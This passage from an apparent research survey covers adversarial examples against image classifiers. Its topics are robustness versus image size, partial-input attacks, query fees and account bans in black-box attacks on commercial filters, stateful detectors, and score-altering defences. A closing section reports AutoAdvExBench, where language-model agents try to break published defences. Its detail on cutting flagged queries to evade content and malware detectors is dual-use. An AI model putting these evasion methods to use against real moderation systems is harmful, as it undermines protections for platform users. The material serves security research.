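The proof bounds the required perturbation from below and above. A classifier for enlarged digits can first average each block and then use the best classifier for the original size. With b = 2, averaging at least halves the ℓ2 length of any perturbation, so the attacker needs one at least twice as long as for the original digits. Conversely, an attacker can take a perturbation for the small image and repeat each value four times, which exactly doubles its length and keeps the change per pixel the same.

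Without adversarial training, classifiers for enlarged digits were much easier to fool than those for the originals. With adversarial training, the perturbation needed for a given success rate roughly doubled in length each time the image's sides doubled, from 28 to 56 pixels and from 56 to 112, as the theorem predicts. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that ordinary training caused the extra vulnerability, and that dimension had no fundamental effect.

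Shafahi and colleagues compared 56×56 digit images, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Both tasks have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 photographs, which vary more within each class and therefore have a lower maximum density U.

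Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues find the digit experiment inconclusive because its images are so simple. But the averaging argument also applies to photographs. A classifier for 256×256 images can average each 4×4 block and pass the result to a network for 64×64 images. It is as accurate as the small network is on the averaged images, and fooling it takes at least as large an MSE as fooling the small network. More pixels alone therefore can't force the required MSE down. The decline in the four-resolution experiment must come from how the networks use the finer detail in large images, or from how they were trained. That detail is useful, since the networks for larger images were usually more accurate on clean images. It isn't known whether a classifier could keep this accuracy without becoming easier to fool.

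In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) also resized images, from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then used four white-box methods to attack networks trained on the resized images. Robustness generally fell as images grew, but under every attack except Carlini–Wagner it was also poor for very small images. Sun and colleagues suspect that the networks overfitted when the inputs were too small, since accuracy on clean images dropped as well. All of the networks had ordinary training, under which Shafahi and colleagues also found that larger images were more vulnerable.

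*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) compares ImageNet crops of 56, 112 and 224 pixels a side and finds that larger inputs may be easier to attack. Cropping can also change how much of an object is visible, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

*From Attack to Defense* (2024) found the opposite when it tested the label-only attacks HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack: smaller images were generally more vulnerable. It attributes this to their lower resolution and simpler features. Query limits could also explain the result. A label-only attacker needs more queries to estimate a direction in a larger space, so a large image can have a smaller adversarial perturbation that the attacker doesn't find before running out of queries. White-box and black-box experiments can therefore give different results about which images are easier to attack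 without contradicting each other.

### Attacks confined to part of the input

All of these resizing experiments required a new network, or at least a new classifier, for each image size. Godfrey and colleagues kept the network fixed and varied how much of the input the attacker could change. This matters in practice for systems that combine several sensors, where an attacker may control only some of them.

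They ran PGD on classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, restricting each perturbation to k of the d dimensions. In some tests the attacker could change k randomly chosen coordinates, and in others the perturbation had to lie in a random k-dimensional subspace. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the success rate dropped substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. The success rate depended almost entirely on a single number, which combines k with the perturbation budget:

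ε · k/d under the ℓ∞ norm

ε · √(k/d) under the ℓ2 norm

An attacker who controls a tenth of the coordinates thus needs ten times the usual ε under ℓ∞ but only about three times under ℓ2. Someone who has measured a model's robustness to attacks on the whole input can use these formulas to estimate the risk from an attacker who controls only part of it.

The linear classifier used earlier, with weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and a score of 0.3, shows where the ℓ∞ formula comes from. An attacker who controls all four coordinates needs ε = 0.3/8 = 0.0375. Controlling only the first and third raises this to 0.3/5 = 0.06, and controlling only the second and fourth raises it to 0.3/3 = 0.1. On average, two coordinates have half of the total absolute weight, so a typical ε is twice the original, or 0.075. The rule does not hold under the ℓ1 norm. The best attack on a linear classifier then applies the whole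 perturbation to the coordinate with the largest weight, so the size needed depends on whether the attacker controls that coordinate.

Godfrey and colleagues consider this good evidence that adversarial examples result from locally linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces. Shafahi and colleagues' bound doesn't obviously fit the data, because it would make success under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ independent of k. Godfrey and colleagues don't call this a contradiction, since the bound was meant to prove that adversarial examples exist, not to predict success rates.

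They also suggest that an attack confined to k dimensions is like an unrestricted attack on a k-dimensional input. This is less certain, because restricting the attacker leaves the network and its original score unchanged, whereas a network trained on smaller images learns different weights and may separate the classes by a different margin. With the enlarged digits, for example, the best classifier gains as much from the extra dimensions as the attacker does.

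The CLIP classifiers in the four-resolution experiment come closest to combining the two approaches. Their image encoder was never retrained, and it received every picture resized to 224×224 pixels. The attacker could therefore make only smooth changes to the encoder's input when the original picture was 64 pixels wide, but could make finer ones at 400 pixels. Without a defence, the MSE needed on Food-30 fell from 3.99 × 10⁻⁶ at 64 pixels to 0.61 × 10⁻⁶ at 400, although the perturbation's total length rose from 0.22 to 0.54. The attacker's greater freedom probably explains part of that fall, but the larger pictures also gave the encoder more detail, and the researchers trained a new final classifier for each size.

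## Costs beyond the query count: money, detection and effort

An attacker who uses a paid classification service pays for every query. Large cloud providers have typically charged $1 to $2 per 1,000 images for automatic labelling. At $1.50 per 1,000, 5,000 queries cost $7.50. The table applies this price to query counts from earlier sections.

| Attack | Queries per image | Fee per image |
|---|---|---|
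| SimBA, untargeted | 1,665 (average) | $2.50 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 5,000 | $7.50 |
| NES, targeted, all scores | 11,550 (median) | $17.33 |
| NES, targeted, top class and its score only | 49,624 (median) | $74.44 |
| ZOO, untargeted | Up to 384,000 | $576 |
| Boundary Attack, run to convergence | 1.2 million | $1,800 |

Training a substitute model on the target's answers costs even less per image, because the attacker pays for the queries only once. The 800 queries in the Amazon test would cost $1.20 at this price.

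Fees are a bigger problem for researchers, who need results on many images. Testing a 5,000-query attack on 1,000 images costs $7,500. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) note in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that the few label-only attacks tested on commercial systems were tried on only three to five images each because of the expense.

### Queries that draw attention

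Many classifiers exist to catch something, such as malware or banned images. When such a system labels an input as bad, it may also restrict or close the sender's account. Debenedetti and colleagues call these queries "flagged" and give them a separate price:

cost = (all queries) · c₀ + (flagged queries) · c_flagged

Here c₀ is the base cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. A query is flagged whenever the classifier labels its picture as banned, even if the picture is harmless.

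Label-only attacks make many flagged queries because about half of their random probes around the decision boundary, and about half of the queries in each binary search, fall on the flagged side. Debenedetti and colleagues recounted the queries made by standard attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, treating the image's original label as the flagged one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median perturbation of 10 in ℓ2 norm or 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm. The last two columns give the fee at $1.50 per 1,000 queries and the number of accounts used up if each allows seven flagged queries.

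| Norm | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Fee | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) | $14.60 | 711 |
| ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) | $6.83 | 549 |
| ℓ2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) | $4.31 | 219 |
| ℓ2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) | $2.63 | 137 |
| ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) | $5.39 | 256 |
| ℓ∞ | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) | $0.49 | 35 |

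An attack that costs a few dollars in fees can use up hundreds of accounts. The Boundary Attack needs less than half as many queries as OPT, but the number that get flagged is only 23% lower.

The limit of seven comes from Meta's published rules, under which a user loses posting rights for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. Facebook lets users put 1,000 photos in an album, and Twitter allows 2,400 posts a day. Debenedetti and colleagues use such figures to estimate that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. This is an educated guess based on public policies, since platforms reveal little about how their filters work.

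### Trading flagged queries for ordinary ones

The "eggs" in the paper's title come from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with too few eggs for binary search needs more drops. Binary search locates a boundary among 10,000 positions in about 14 queries, about seven of which are flagged. If only two flagged queries are allowed, the search takes up to about 200 queries, and if only one is allowed, it takes up to 10,000.

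Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks to make fewer flagged queries in exchange for more ordinary ones. On ImageNet, their version of RayS made about 140 fewer flagged queries per image and only about 60 more queries in total, so it is better for the attacker under almost any penalty for flagged queries. Their version of HopSkipJump saved about 340 flagged queries but added about 1.1 million ordinary ones. That is worthwhile only if avoiding one flagged query is worth more than about 3,300 ordinary queries, a ratio within the range they estimate. They conclude that ℓ2 attacks of this kind may not be cost-effective against real security systems.

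They also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual content, using 200 ImageNet photographs that another such detector had labelled as explicit with high confidence. To reach a median perturbation of 32/255, the original attack made 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the modified attack made 311, 79 of them flagged. If each account allowed seven violations, the original attack would need 25 accounts and the modified attack 12, although the modified attack would cost more in fees. These account numbers are hypothetical because the service expects explicit images and doesn't punish anyone for sending them.

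Minimising only flagged queries can make the unflagged ones the main expense. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) points out that the modified HopSkipJump makes around a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If an account survives ten violations, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. At 2,400 posts per account per day, making the unflagged queries in a single day would take about 400 more. A slower attacker would need fewer accounts for the unflagged queries because the daily limit resets, whereas a ban may be permanent.

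Their framework takes the cost ratio as an input and minimises the total cost. It changes both the boundary search and the gradient estimate so that fewer queries are of the expensive kind. When all queries cost the same, the boundary search becomes ordinary binary search. The table shows HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 perturbation on one of the networks they tested, with an ordinary query costing 1. The third column shows the calculated number of queries the allowance covers if half are flagged.

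| Cost of a flagged query | Total allowance | Queries it buys | Standard attack | Cost-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 6,667 | 2.24 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 2,970 | 4.66 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 500 | 23.72 | 12.28 |

Salmani and colleagues report an improvement of up to 40% in some settings, though in the third row the perturbation shrinks by 54%. The gain is small at low cost ratios, and GeoDA, one of the four attacks they adapted, did slightly worse at a ratio of 2. Even the cost-aware attack needs a much larger perturbation at a ratio of 1,000 than at 100, so heavy penalties for flagged queries protect a system.

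Counting flagged queries also changes how other black-box attacks compare. Score-based attacks usually start from the original input, so nearly all of their queries are flagged until they succeed. A pure transfer attack makes no flagged queries while computing the perturbation, which partly makes up for its lower success rate.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

Defenders can also detect query attacks because they send long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed storing each user's past queries and raising an alarm when a new one is unusually close to many of them. Blacklight (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) stores a compact fingerprint of each query and looks for close matches among all earlier ones, so an attacker can't avoid detection just by opening a new account.

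Such detectors penalize similar queries, whatever label they receive. This works against the exchange described above, which replaces a few hundred flagged queries with a huge number of near-copies. Debenedetti and colleagues left this kind of monitoring out of their cost model. Researchers have since defeated such detectors with attacks adapted to them.

### Altering the scores

Another defence makes the answers to queries less useful to an attacker. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) change the probabilities that a classifier returns while keeping the top label the same. They choose the change so that the slopes an attacker measures point away from the direction that would lower the classifier's confidence. The same input always gets the same answer, so an attacker can't remove the distortion by repeating a query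 and averaging the results.

Their theory relates the damage to the angle θ between the true gradient and the one the attacker sees. For very small random steps, the probability that the attacker misjudges whether a step helps is about θ/180°. At 50°, a typical angle in their ImageNet measurements, the attacker misjudges about 28% of steps.

Each attack could use up to 1,000 queries per image. The table gives some results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The reported averages cover only successful attacks, so the last two columns give the total number of queries, including 1,000 for each failure, divided by the number of successes.

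| Attack | Success, undefended | Success, defended | Queries per success, undefended | Queries per success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 99.4% | 30.7% | 119 | 2,270 |
| Bandit, ℓ∞ | 98.0% | 28.1% | 206 | 2,660 |
| Square Attack, ℓ2 | 87.8% | 4.2% | 606 | 23,100 |

At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the defence raises the price of a successful ℓ2 Square Attack from about $0.91 to $35. It is unclear why the effect is so large, because the average angle on CIFAR-10 was only 25° to 28°, which an attacker could offset on a flat boundary with about a quarter more random directions. Sudden jumps between the altered scores of neighbouring images may matter more than the misleading direction.

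Javeri and colleagues also tried two adapted versions of Square Attack on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. One averages the answers to repeated queries, and the other reverses direction when progress stalls. The better one succeeded on 30.1% of images, compared with 33.8% for the ordinary ℓ∞ version against the same model. Neither adaptation was designed for this defence, so the test provides little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

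Keeping the top label also limits the protection, because an attacker can ignore the scores. RayS needed a median of 328 queries to get within 8/255 on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, and altered scores wouldn't change that count. The defence also adds about 15% to the computation per answer and makes the probabilities less accurate. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, roughly twice the total under an earlier score-altering defence.

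### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) object to the emphasis on optimised perturbations in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They argue that people who attack deployed systems mostly use simple tactics, and that companies therefore give defences against adversarial examples a low priority. One of their case studies covers phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector that analyses screenshots, using simple tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. Another describes the layers of checks around a classifier at Facebook, where fooling the model is only part of the attacker's task. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to state threat models in terms of what an attack costs and what the attacker gains.

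White-box tests are usually defended as a measure of the worst case, and they are a good check on claims of robustness because a model that resists only today's tricks isn't robust. Simple tricks may be common only because they still work, and attackers could switch to stronger methods once defenders block them. Case studies also miss attacks that nobody noticed. But a white-box accuracy of zero is almost no help in predicting how often people will attack a system or whether they will use gradient-based methods.

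### Changes that real objects allow

Deployed systems also restrict what an attacker can submit. An image service accepts pixel values in steps of 1/255, but RayS normally measures distances to within 0.001, about a quarter of a step. Debenedetti and colleagues had to use the coarser steps on the commercial detector, and they suspect this is why fooling it required such large perturbations.

Programs are much harder to change than images. A malware detector typically turns a program into a list of features, such as the functions it calls, and a gradient shows which features to change. But there may be no working program with the resulting list. Removing a network call might lower the detector's score but also stop the malware from working. Adding harmless code brings in other features, which may raise the score again.

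Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out these limits in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The attacker can use only the transformations available for that kind of object, and must preserve what the object does. The result must also look plausible and survive any preprocessing that would remove the changes. A norm doesn't measure any of these limits, so a small perturbation in feature space can be impossible to make in the actual object, while a large one can be easy. The limits make attacks harder, but Pierazzi and colleagues still produced working Android malware that evaded detectors.

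### The effort of breaking a defence

Researchers rarely report how long it takes a person to adapt an attack to a defence. The best available measurements are for AI agents and come from *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models can break published defences. It contains 51 implementations of defences from research code and another 24, rewritten to be easy to analyse, from a self-study course. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unmodified images.

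The first version of the benchmark, from March 2025, reports costs of $0.51 per defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 for OpenAI's o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke about 13% of the real-world defences, so each success cost roughly $4. The July version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports higher success rates.

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real-world defences broken |
|---|---|---|
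| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Two models with nearly the same score on the exercises differed by more than a factor of two on real code. These rates date from mid-2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

Much of the difficulty was ordinary software work. In the March version, the best agent on real-world code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to classify images in a usable form. It obtained gradients for 22, and succeeded with a one-step attack on 13 and an iterative attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, largely because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Even with a few hours of manual effort on each paper, Carlini and colleagues could reproduce only 46 of the 211 papers with public code that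 they started from.

However, the agent never found a fix when a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction. Fixing such a gradient takes the most expertise, but the dollar figures cover only what the agents spent, not the work a person would have to do where the agents failed.
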